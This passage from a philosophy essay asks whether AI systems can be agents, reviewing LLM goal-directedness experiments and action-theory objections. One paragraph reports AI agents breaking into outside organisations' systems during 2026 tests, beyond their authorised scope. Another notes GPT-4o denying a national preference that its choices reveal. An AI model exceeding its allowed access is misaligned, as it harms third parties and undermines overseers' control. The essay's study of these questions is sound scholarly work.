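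The embodied theorist can reply that the committee borrows its agency from its living members, who read the applications and understand the rule. List considers a similar worry about what Pettit calls "conversability", the capacity to respond to others' reasons and to give reasons in return. The worry is that a company may be conversable only because its staff are. List answers that what matters is whether the company responds to reasons as a company, however it manages this. That seems right as a defence of corporate agency, but it leaves open whether something with no living parts could respond to reasons. Every group agent we know of has agents as members, so groups are evidence that an agent doesn't need a living body of its own, but not that agency can exist without living things.

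Machines could easily do some of the members' work. A spreadsheet could derive the verdict on liability from the judges' votes on the premises, without any loss to the court. If programs also replaced the judges, the court's ability to respond to reasons would depend on what those programs could do, which we couldn't learn by studying human courts. Philosophers have begun to consider groups that are partly human and partly artificial. The programme for the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) workshop included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group can be blameworthy.

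### From companies to AI systems

List describes group agents as AI systems that run on social rather than electronic hardware. Anyone who accepts that companies are agents can't exclude an AI system merely because it isn't alive, isn't conscious or owes its existence to people, since these objections would exclude companies too.

List acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect, because people make up a company, whereas designers only cause an AI system to exist. This difference strengthens the case for AI agency in one respect, because an AI system may need little human input once it is running, so it is harder to argue that its acts are really somebody else's. List compares designers to parents, who helped make their adult children what they are but don't perform their actions. The difference also weakens the case, since a company can rely on its members to understand reasons and an AI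 system has no members. List replies that a different mechanism could make an AI system conversable, but did not claim in 2021 that any truly conversable system existed.

List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or somebody else takes on the responsibility. List describes two ways to build such a system. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which would make compliance easier to verify but require them to put morality into code. Or they could train it on many examples, such as traffic situations paired with the right response, which might match human judgment better but would be harder to check in advance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's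 quality.

Neither programming nor training guarantees self-binding. A car with a programmed rule might only conform to it, and a trained car might match thousands of good decisions without treating any as a standard. A company's minutes and its members' testimony can help show why it kept to a policy. With an AI system, researchers have to rely more on experiments, as engineers would with the hospital robot.

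## Experiments on AI agents

Most recent experiments that bear on modelling, action and self-binding use large language models, either alone or inside a larger system that can act. A trained model by itself only predicts text. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually count pure predictors as agents. AlphaFold, for example, identifies protein structures but takes no actions beyond predicting and categorising.

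### What tools add

Engineers make a text-predicting model more like an agent by running it in a loop with ordinary software. Suppose a programmer asks such a system to fix a bug. The model writes a command to open a file, and a separate program runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then writes an edit and a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the input, so the model can use it in the next edit. The model is still predicting text, but its predictions now change files, and the changed files affect its later predictions.

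This loop can give the system causal efficacy on the strong reading, because the system steers towards working code and compensates when an edit fails. Chai and Railton point out that people still set most of the end goals of AI agents, leaving the agents free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But a sailor who is told where to go still controls the boat, so this limit doesn't count against causal efficacy.

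METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A long horizon is evidence of planning and control, but not of dependable control, because the system still fails half the time at that length. It also does not show whether the system would give up a task because a rule forbade it.

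### Which part of the system might be an agent

The agent could be at least four things: the trained weights, one running instance, a persona, or the model together with its tools. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns text into predictions. They contain a lot of information about the world, but they normally stay the same while the system works, so they can't indicate that a test has just failed. The states that do indicate this belong to a running instance, which is one run of the model on one growing text. Like the weather-forecasting program, an instance without tools can affect the world only if somebody reads its output and acts on it.

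A persona is the character whose words the model produces, such as a polite assistant or, on request, a pirate. One set of weights can produce many personas, and many instances can produce the same one. A persona can act only through an instance, just as a company's policy has an effect only when somebody applies it. So although a commitment such as "never lie" may seem to belong to the persona, an instance has to carry it out.

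The best candidate for an agent is a model instance together with its instructions, notes and tools, because this combination tracks the situation in its states, affects the world, and has rules it could use to correct itself. If the notes carry over between runs, the same agent might last through many of them, as a company outlasts its staff. If a firm starts a thousand instances at once, there are a thousand candidates, and whether they also form a group agent depends on how the firm organises them.

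The choice of candidate agent, such as the weights or a single instance, affects what an experiment can show. Researchers often ask a model the same question dozens of times in separate runs. If the answers differ, the weights don't produce a stable answer, but no single instance has contradicted itself.

### A map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a map inside a language model as it navigated a maze. They gave a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text drawing of a whole grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times, and they compared every move with the best available one. The grids varied in size and wall density.

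The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Its results didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the starting point and the goal. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the task rather than to some incidental feature of the layout. However, the test could miss a directional habit. A model that tended to move up would do better on some rotated grids and worse on others, and these differences could cancel out across many random grids.

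To look for the map, they trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is in a square from the model's internal activity and the square's coordinates. The best type of probe, reading the activity just before the model began to reason about its move, identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. It often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal's true position, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the probe was less accurate about the grid, but another probe was better at predicting the next move.

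The researchers then compared the model's moves with the map they had decoded. Suppose the decoded map shows the goal too far to the left, and the model walks left past the real goal. That move is wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

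That average should be compared with chance. In the densest mazes, each square has one best move and three wrong ones, so a random wrong move could match a mistaken map about a third of the time, and the figure was only 37%. The result is more convincing for open grids with a few walls, where the figure was above 80%.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe found. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the map guides the moves, this should change the moves. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe had read the map, didn't change them. They changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only where the model read the grid or was about to output its move. The map may therefore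 be a by-product of whatever guides the moves.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move correct 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, but it never got all of the first five correct in more than about 7% of cases. Random guessing would get all five correct 0.1% of the time, but paths across a grid often repeat the same move, so guessing the same move five times would probably also beat random guessing.

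The model has internal states that carry information about the grid and can be wrong about it, but the evidence that these states guide its moves is suggestive at best. Even if the states do guide its moves, the strong reading of epistemic access also requires the model to compare the results of different moves, which these probes did not test.

### Predicting planets without Newton's law

A system can predict its surroundings very well but have an odd model of them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict gravitational forces, giving it 1% of the true values for our solar system. A model that had learned Newton's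 mechanics should have been able to predict the rest, but this one predicted them poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was Newton's law.

Their general method is to retrain a model on many small invented tasks and see how it extrapolates. Suppose two sequences of moves in the board game Othello lead to the same board. If the model has learned to rely on the board, it should treat the two sequences alike on any new task that depends only on the board. It should also treat sequences that lead to different boards differently. Models trained on Othello nearly always predicted legal moves, but they did badly on this test. They tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers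 retrained one model to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some pieces wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves.

These models do seem to contain some information about the board. A transformer already trained on Othello could learn to identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training. It seems to have learned a partial representation of the board, with the details its training rewarded. That is enough for the weak reading of epistemic access, but it is a poor basis for choosing between actions if the task changes.

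Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the planetary result depended on how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. That setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin a random initial code, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that the transformer learned to tolerate its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could use.

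| Positions the transformer could see | Fit of a linear probe for force | Fit of a linear probe for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the transformer could see a long stretch of the planet's path, it encoded the ellipse that the planet follows, which Liu and colleagues call a Keplerian model. When it could see only a short stretch, it encoded the force on the planet, as in Newton's theory. The Keplerian transformer made better long-range predictions.

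Both count as models, and the difference between them would matter most if something disturbed the orbit. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, a system that worked from forces could continue from the planet's latest positions, while a system that fitted an ellipse to the last hundred positions would still be using data from the old orbit. Similarly, the thermostat and the relearning controller performed equally well until somebody rewired the heater. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

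Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the orbits in five solar systems and ten force values for each system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. This is weak evidence about current models, because the test covered only five systems and the models tested are now more than a year old.

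### Keeping to an instruction

Arghal and colleagues also tested how well their agent kept to its goal despite distractions. In some grids, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in all 100 attempts. In other grids, which had a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time.

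The researchers suspect that the instruction competed with an association the model had learned in training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The agent clearly responded to its instruction, because it nearly always reached the goal in the grids with a key but no door. But an agent can follow an instruction partially, and another influence can change its route without stopping it from reaching the goal. The conflict was also mild, because nobody had told the agent to leave the key alone. A version with that prohibition would test adherence to a rule more directly.

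Agents have also gone much further beyond what people authorised. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and a report by Anadolu Agency (July 2026). These incidents show that such agents have effects in the world and don't reliably stay within the limits on their scope, though they may still follow many other rules.

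### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences that fit together. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a single scale that could explain each model's choices. On their statistical model, the value of each outcome varies along a bell curve with its own average $m$ and variance $v$. To compare outcomes $x$ and $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

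$$d=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. It is one half if the averages are equal and approaches 1 as $x$'s average rises further above $y$'s.

This scale fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a kitten, a kitten to a puppy, and a puppy to a parrot. Choices between three pairs can come out eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option that ranked highest on their own scale more than 60% of the time.

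These are mostly stated preferences, and the models' choices did not put any real painting at risk. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a model prefers, but it hides inconsistency. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, its answer changes when only the order changes, but the two answers cancel out and the model appears indifferent.

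A more basic problem is that a consistent ranking doesn't require self-binding, and neither did the delivery robot's fixed exchange rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the stable weighing of goals that Shea asks for, but not about self-binding to rules.

One result comes closer to testing self-binding. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. If it accepts the rule that all lives count equally, its choices breach that rule. A researcher could show the model its earlier choices and check whether it revises them and whether its later choices about other countries also change. An apology alone, like the dog's guilty look, would be weak evidence that the model binds itself to the rule.

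### Errors over long tasks

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to lose track of what it was doing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail in a consistent way, as they would if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They generally ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}\qquad \text{Incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

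Bias is the error in the system's average result, and variance is the spread of its results around that average. Take a programming task with one test, which the agent passes with probability $p$. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average squared error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, and the variance is $p(1-p)$. So

$$\text{Incoherence}=\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p$$

An agent that always fails has an incoherence of 0, and an agent that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9. High incoherence therefore means that an agent's failures are not systematic, not that it performs badly. Low incoherence is not proof of a wrong goal, because an agent that can't do the task will also fail every time.

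Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, although the trend for hard questions was noisy.

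Hägele and colleagues measured variation between runs, and they expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But an agent pursues a goal within a run. Suppose an agent spends two hundred steps in one run deleting files to save space, and two hundred steps in another copying them for safety, when nobody wanted either. Each run is a steady pursuit of a different wrong goal, yet the difference between them counts as incoherence under their measure. That seems right if the candidate agent is the set of weights, but if it is a running instance, there were two agents and both were coherent.

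To find out whether an instance keeps a commitment, researchers would have to follow it through a single run. For example, they could ask a programming agent at the start never to use a certain library, then check whether it still avoided that library two hundred steps later.

### Which grade of self-binding each test could detect

| Test | What the researchers varied | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
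| Useless key (Arghal and colleagues) | Keys, doors and paths | How reliably an agent adheres to an instruction |
| Forced choices (Mazeika and colleagues) | Pairs of outcomes and their order | Conformity to standards of consistency |
| Repeated runs (Hägele and colleagues) | Random variation between runs | Whether behaviour conforms to a target in the same way each time |

None of these tests could detect self-correction in the relevant sense, which requires an agent to register errors in its own conduct. A programming agent revises its code when the code fails a test, but so far that shows only that it registers errors in the code.

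Engineers could test whether an agent corrects itself after breaking a rule by telling a programming agent not to change the test files, then giving it a formatting tool that rewrites every file in the project without warning. An agent that merely adheres to the rule will avoid editing the tests directly but carry on after the tool has changed them. An agent that corrects itself will notice the changes, restore the files, and exclude them the next time it uses the tool. The engineers should also run a copy of the agent without the rule, to check that the rule causes the corrections.

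The engineers could test for assessment by varying the reason for the rule, telling some copies of the agent that another team is relying on the test files and others that the team has finished with them. If the rule rests on a reason that the agent represents, only the second group should propose dropping it. A single success would not prove much, because language models learn from the writing of many conscientious programmers and could reproduce a familiar habit. The engineers would need to test many rules, including some that no programmer has followed.

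### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

In each of these experiments, researchers first decided which goal, preference or rule to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a system fits the framework used to describe it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern behavioural measures, such as one from 2024 that counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that its behaviour is what one would predict if it were optimising for that goal. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does just as well as one that is searching. They accept that such problems are technical and that researchers could fix them.

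A system may also fail because it lacks ability, however strongly it is directed at the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then measures how far the model uses those abilities on a larger task. If a model could take many measurements to get an accurate estimate but stops after one, it lacks goal-directedness rather than skill. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary of the results, goal-directedness measured this way differs from performance and generalises across tasks.

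It is harder to determine how specific an agent's goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat before nightfall. Any finite record of its behaviour fits many such goals, just as the hospital robot's record fitted a rule with an exception for heavy loads. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the problem grows when agents respond to one another. If a mouse sees a rival move away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the rival is bluffing, and calculating the best strategies quickly becomes impractical.

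In their view, looking inside the system doesn't remove these difficulties. Different systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal states. A goal may also depend on something outside the system, as when a mouse searching for cheese represents it only as something yellow. To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

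That experiment weakens the case for probes less than it seems to, because it compared the raw weights of many separately trained networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues examined the activity of a single network while it worked. A probe that works on one network doesn't have to work on others with the same goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no test can produce a complete list of a system's goals without assumptions about what to look for. But, as with the choice of frame, the answer isn't up to the observer once the question is specific enough. If one researcher thinks the mouse wants cheese and another thinks it wants anything yellow, they can put a yellow sponge in the maze. The useless key was a similar test for the language model, because it distinguished the goal of reaching the goal square from the goal of collecting whatever looks like progress. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that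 measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, but researchers would still have to decide which patterns count as persistence or sensitivity to norms.

Probing an agent's internal states is most useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour. Suppose two agents take the same path left past the goal square, one because it represents the goal as further left and the other because it is heading for a key. A good probe would find a misplaced goal only in the first. Further behavioural tests, such as removing the key, could also distinguish them, but these take many trials and may not be possible once the agent is deployed.

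Probes have different limits from behavioural tests. A probe can detect only what researchers have trained it to detect, as Liu and colleagues admit about their search for forces. It can also read information from a state that has no effect on what the system does. To confirm that an internal state is the agent's belief about where the goal is, researchers would have to change only that state, so that it represented the goal as being on the right, and see whether the agent turned right. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in every layer, which is too crude for this test because it could also change many other states.

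## Objections from the theory of action

Even if researchers changed a single internal state of a language model and showed that its map of a grid caused its moves, many philosophers of action would say that this didn't show that the model had acted, because an internal state can cause the movement it represents and the movement can still be an accident.

### The climber and the overheated gripper

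The best-known example comes from a 1973 essay in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to escape the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do so by loosening his grip. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, and the same desire and belief would have explained it if he had let go on purpose, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

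A robot can have the same kind of accident. Suppose a delivery robot plans to release a tray that is heavier than its rules allow it to carry. Working out where to put the tray keeps its processor so busy that the gripper overheats, and a safety switch springs it open. Without the plan, the gripper would have stayed shut, so the plan made a difference to what happened. The robot was right about the tray's weight, and dropping the tray complied with its rule. All three conditions seem to hold, yet the robot dropped the tray by accident.

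This example is partly harmless, because the three conditions say what an agent is, not which of its movements are actions. A person who falls over is still an agent. But the example counts against the weak reading of causal efficacy, because a system whose plans only ever took effect through lucky accidents would have efficacy on that reading without ever acting.

One repair is to require events to unfold as the agent planned. This handles a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The repair helps less with the climber, because the causal chain goes wrong between his mind and his hand. Requiring a further desire, to loosen his grip now, wouldn't help, since that desire could unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action.

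In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that adding detail to a plan doesn't rule out accidents, because a more detailed accident can still fit the plan. If the killer's plan specifies a shot to the chest, the bullet might hit a bulletproof vest and knock the victim onto a knife. Di Nucci also discusses Markus Schlosser's proposal that an intention must cause a movement in virtue of its content. Nervousness has no content, so the climber's causal chain fails this test, as does one that runs through heat in a gripper. But Torbjörn Tännsjö points out that successful actions also include parts without content, such as many of the small leg movements in kicking a ball. Similarly, neither the heat nor the current in a working gripper's motor is about the tray.

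Both accidents most obviously lack control, which Harry Frankfurt made the mark of action in "The Problem of Action" (1978). On his account, behaviour is purposive when something stands ready to adjust it if it goes off course, and it is action when the agent does this guiding. The adjustments need not occur. A driver coasting downhill, like Ferrero's sailor, may never touch the controls and still be guiding the car, as long as the driver is ready and able to intervene. The robot could not have stopped its gripper from opening, even if it had changed its plan halfway through.

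*The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021) bases its definition of agency on how dependably a system succeeds. An agent has control over carrying out a plan if it can do so repeatedly in varying circumstances. A hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run has carried out his plan perfectly, but he lacks control because he would hardly ever do it again. For Shepherd, a plan causes behaviour non-deviantly when the plan is among the causes, the degree of success is fairly normal for that agent in such circumstances, and the agent's behaviour usually achieves that success when it comes about by the same causal route.

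We can apply this to the robot by considering a hundred slight variations in the temperature of the room, the weight of the tray and the position of the table. If the ordinary route through the motor would put the tray safely on the table in 96 of them, and the route through overheating would do so in three, the overheating route is deviant. We can make this calculation without mentioning a mind or a living body, so a structural definition can use it.

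Frequency alone may not be enough. Suppose that whenever a climber wants to drop someone, the desire makes him so nervous that his hand opens. The desire always causes the movement, but he still doesn't let go intentionally. Requiring that he could have stopped his hand would exclude this case, but also a typist's keystroke that is too quick to stop once begun. A better requirement, close to one that Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1979, is that the movement be sensitive to the details of the plan. The typist would have hit a different key, or the same key a second later, if she had planned to. The climber's hand opens in the same way whether he plans to let go now, gently, or after his companion has reached a ledge.

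Together, repeatability and sensitivity to the plan answer the objection well. They make the strong reading of causal efficacy more precise, and deviant chains are a good reason to reject the weak reading. But they don't handle another of Di Nucci's examples, in which Ian shoots at Jen and an invisible superhero takes over the bullet in mid-air and steers it exactly where Ian had planned. If the superhero always does this, the result is repeatable and sensitive to the details of Ian's plan, but the superhero controls the bullet, not Ian.

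### The disappearing agent

It can also be hard to say whose control it is within a single body. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen to compensate. Frankfurt counts this as purposive movement but not as action, because a mechanism in the person guides it rather than the person. Shepherd likewise requires a plan to be a state of the agent rather than of, for example, the agent's early visual system, but relies on an intuitive understanding of that difference. If we need to identify the agent before we can tell which guidance is the agent's, we can't use guidance to explain what an agent is.

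A broader form of this worry is the disappearing agent objection. On the standard theory, beliefs and desires cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. Each of these is something that goes on in a person, as digestion is. A description of only such things doesn't include anyone doing anything, so critics conclude that it leaves out the agent. A structural definition seems open to the same objection, because it describes a map, a controller and rules that affect one another.

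David Velleman gave this objection its best-known form in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. His replies grow sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that accumulated grievances had led him to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his remarks. His own attitudes caused the quarrel, but it seems to him that they did so without his participation.

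Velleman's solution is that the desire to act in accordance with reasons can play the agent's role, which is to side with some motives against others. People can't stand back from their concern for reasons and ask whether to act on it, as they can from a grudge, because that question is itself about reasons.

Self-binding could also show what an agent stands by. A robot might have a strong drive to recharge and a rule that it must finish urgent deliveries first. If it corrects itself whenever the drive makes it turn back, its corrections show that it stands by the rule rather than the drive. Velleman could likewise say that he would have counted his sharp replies as a mistake if he had noticed what motivated them.

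Alfred Mele objects that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, the human agent is the human being who acts. A person who quarrels without knowing why still participates, but defectively, so Mele suggests that the problem is a "shrinking agent" rather than a disappearing one. This seems right, and it applies equally to the robot. The agent is the whole robot, and its rule store is only one part. Self-binding then helps explain which actions a system endorses, but the system could act without it.

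We still need to explain why a person guides their hands but not their pupils. A structural answer is that hand movements depend on what the person knows, wants and has decided, all at once, whereas pupils respond mostly to light and very little to decisions. Guidance belongs to the whole system to the extent that it depends on the system's model, goals and any rules it holds. This also explains Ian's case, because after the superhero takes over, the corrections to the bullet's path depend on the superhero's perception and skill, not Ian's.

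Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, proposes a single answer to deviance and the disappearing agent: agents control behaviour they are disposed to endorse. Baril requires only a disposition because requiring actual endorsement would lead to a regress. The disposition would need to be specified carefully, since a ruthless climber might be willing to endorse his hand's opening even though it was an accident.

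Jennifer Hornsby's version of the objection is harder to answer. She argues that adding another mental state can't supply the missing agent, because an account of states and events causing one another doesn't describe anyone doing anything. Thomas Nagel, Korsgaard and Bilgrami hold a related view, that we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many find this unsatisfactory because it leaves unexplained how anyone can control their actions in a world of causes. A defender of a structural definition can add that a description of pistons and valves can explain how an engine runs without mentioning the engine. Hornsby would deny that people are like engines in this respect. But her objection applies as much to structural accounts of human beings as to those of robots, so it gives no reason to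 treat the two differently.

### Whether organisation causes anything

A different objection starts from the parts of the system. Jaegwon Kim developed the exclusion argument most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). His subject was mental causation, but we can state the argument for a robot that stops at the ward door because of a rule:

1. The robot's rule state depends on its circuits, so it couldn't have been different unless something physical had been different too.
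2. The stopping of the wheels is a physical event, and any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. In this case, that cause is the state of the circuits.
3. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, such as two bullets hitting a heart at the same instant.
4. So if the rule state is distinct from the state of the circuits, it doesn't cause the wheels to stop.

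Functionalists think a rule is distinct from the material that holds it, because a different material could hold the same rule. If the argument works, the organisation that a structural definition relies on never causes anything, and nothing has causal efficacy in the required sense.

Christian List and Peter Menzies replied in "Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle" (2009) by treating causes as difference-makers. A state $F$ makes a difference to an outcome $G$ when both of these conditionals are true:

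$$F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg G$$

$F$ makes the difference to $G$ when $G$ would occur if $F$ were present and would not occur if $F$ were absent. Suppose the robot stores "ward closed" in a memory cell that counts as 1 at any voltage above 1.5 and is now at 3.1 volts. If the cell hadn't been at exactly 3.1 volts, it would probably have been at 3.0 or 3.2, and the robot would still have stopped, so the exact voltage doesn't make the difference. Holding a 1 does, because the robot would have gone in if the cell hadn't held one.

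Whether organisation makes a difference depends on the system. If a fault made the robot stop only when the cell was at exactly 3.1 volts, that voltage, rather than the stored rule, would be the difference-maker, since the robot could have held the same rule at 3.2 volts and gone in. Kim's argument therefore can't settle the question before we examine the particular system.

This approach also helps with rules that forbid things, because an agent often keeps such rules by doing nothing. Carolina Sartorio argues that the standard theory can't easily account for intentional omissions, because the absence of an intention causes them. Randolph Clarke replies that someone who intentionally omits to act usually intends not to act. Under the difference-making account, the stored rule explains why the robot stays out of the ward if the robot would have gone in without the rule.

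Kim could object that making a difference isn't the same as producing an effect, and that only the electric current produces the effect. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, also distinguishes production from dependence, and argues for recognising several kinds of causation in the brain. The structural definition requires only dependence, because its test for causal efficacy is counterfactual. Someone who thinks action requires production would have to explain why, and also worry about whether people's intentions produce anything.

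Another objection, from Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi's *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), is that no experiment can isolate what a higher-level state does, because nobody can change it without changing the physical state beneath it. The paper adds that causes must come before their effects, whereas a higher-level state and its physical basis exist at the same time. These are good objections to the idea that a rule state changes the voltage that realises it, but they have less force here, because the effect in question is that the wheels later stop. Engineers can rewrite the memory cell at several different voltages and check that only the change from 1 to 0 affects whether the wheels stop.

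Ohmura and colleagues' model gives the higher level its own laws. A sequence selects which combination of higher-level quantities the system will control, and feedback then adjusts the physical parts to match. They argue that this sequence doesn't depend on the base level in the way the quantities do. But a physical machine would have to store the sequence somewhere, so changing the sequence would require a physical change. The model therefore still seems open to Kim's argument.

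Agent-causal theories hold that the agent, as a lasting thing, is a cause in its own right. An old objection is that such a cause can't explain when an action happens. A climber exists for years before and after letting go of a rope, so his existence doesn't explain why he lets go at noon. Another objection is that things have their powers because of their properties, so causation by an agent is causation by the agent's states.

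Helen Steward holds in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that an agent must be able either to act or to refrain at the moment of acting, so that the agent settles what happens. She argues that nobody could settle anything if the past and the laws of nature had already fixed it. On this view, a robot running a deterministic program in a deterministic world would not be an agent, and neither would anyone else in that world. Adding a random number generator to the robot would leave the outcome open but wouldn't explain how the robot settles it.

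In a thesis supervised by the geneticist Kevin Mitchell, Potter tries to make agent causation scientifically respectable. Potter uses thermodynamics and systems biology to set out eight criteria for a system that is itself a cause of what it does. Potter also argues that modern physics doesn't support determinism, and that behaviour depends mainly on what things mean to an organism, not on the exact physical details that carry this meaning at a given moment. One of the criteria, which Potter and Mitchell proposed in an earlier paper, is that the system is so integrated that it makes little sense to break it down into separate parts. Ohmura and colleagues object that integration doesn't show that the whole has causal power beyond that of its interacting parts.

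If List and Menzies are right, agents don't need a special causal power of this kind. Potter's claim about meaning is similar to theirs, and it would apply to a robot whose stored rule determined whether it stopped, across many possible voltages. Kim's argument doesn't favour an embodied account either, because if it were right, neither a cell's organisation nor the robot's would have causal power.

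### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A man sawing a plank doesn't have to watch his arm to know that he is sawing. If he doesn't know that the plank is Smith's, he isn't intentionally sawing Smith's plank. If agents must have such knowledge, the three conditions of modelling, action and self-binding seem incomplete. A robot could track its wheels by camera, control them and correct its breaches of its own rules, yet know what it was doing only by observation, as a bystander would.

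Anscombe's own example of a shopping list suggests how a structural definition could reply. A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys butter and the detective writes "margarine", the mistake is in the detective's record, but if the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he does. As with the shopping list, when the robot's conduct doesn't match its plan or rule, the error is in the conduct. Prescriptive coherence therefore already requires states that play part of the role of practical knowledge.

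According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparator models in the psychology of movement hold that the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the resulting movement, then compares the prediction with both the intended movement and the feedback from the senses. On these models, a person feels in control when they match, and a mismatch disrupts that feeling. A robot with such a system could report that it was lowering a tray before its camera showed the tray moving. Engineers could test this by covering the camera. They could also change the robot's plan without changing what it had recently seen, and see whether its report matched the new plan.

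A programming agent that answers "What are you doing?" by rereading its log is like Anscombe's detective, but if its answer comes from the plan controlling its next edit, it is more like the man with the list. The two answers could be worded identically, so researchers would have to trace where each one came from.

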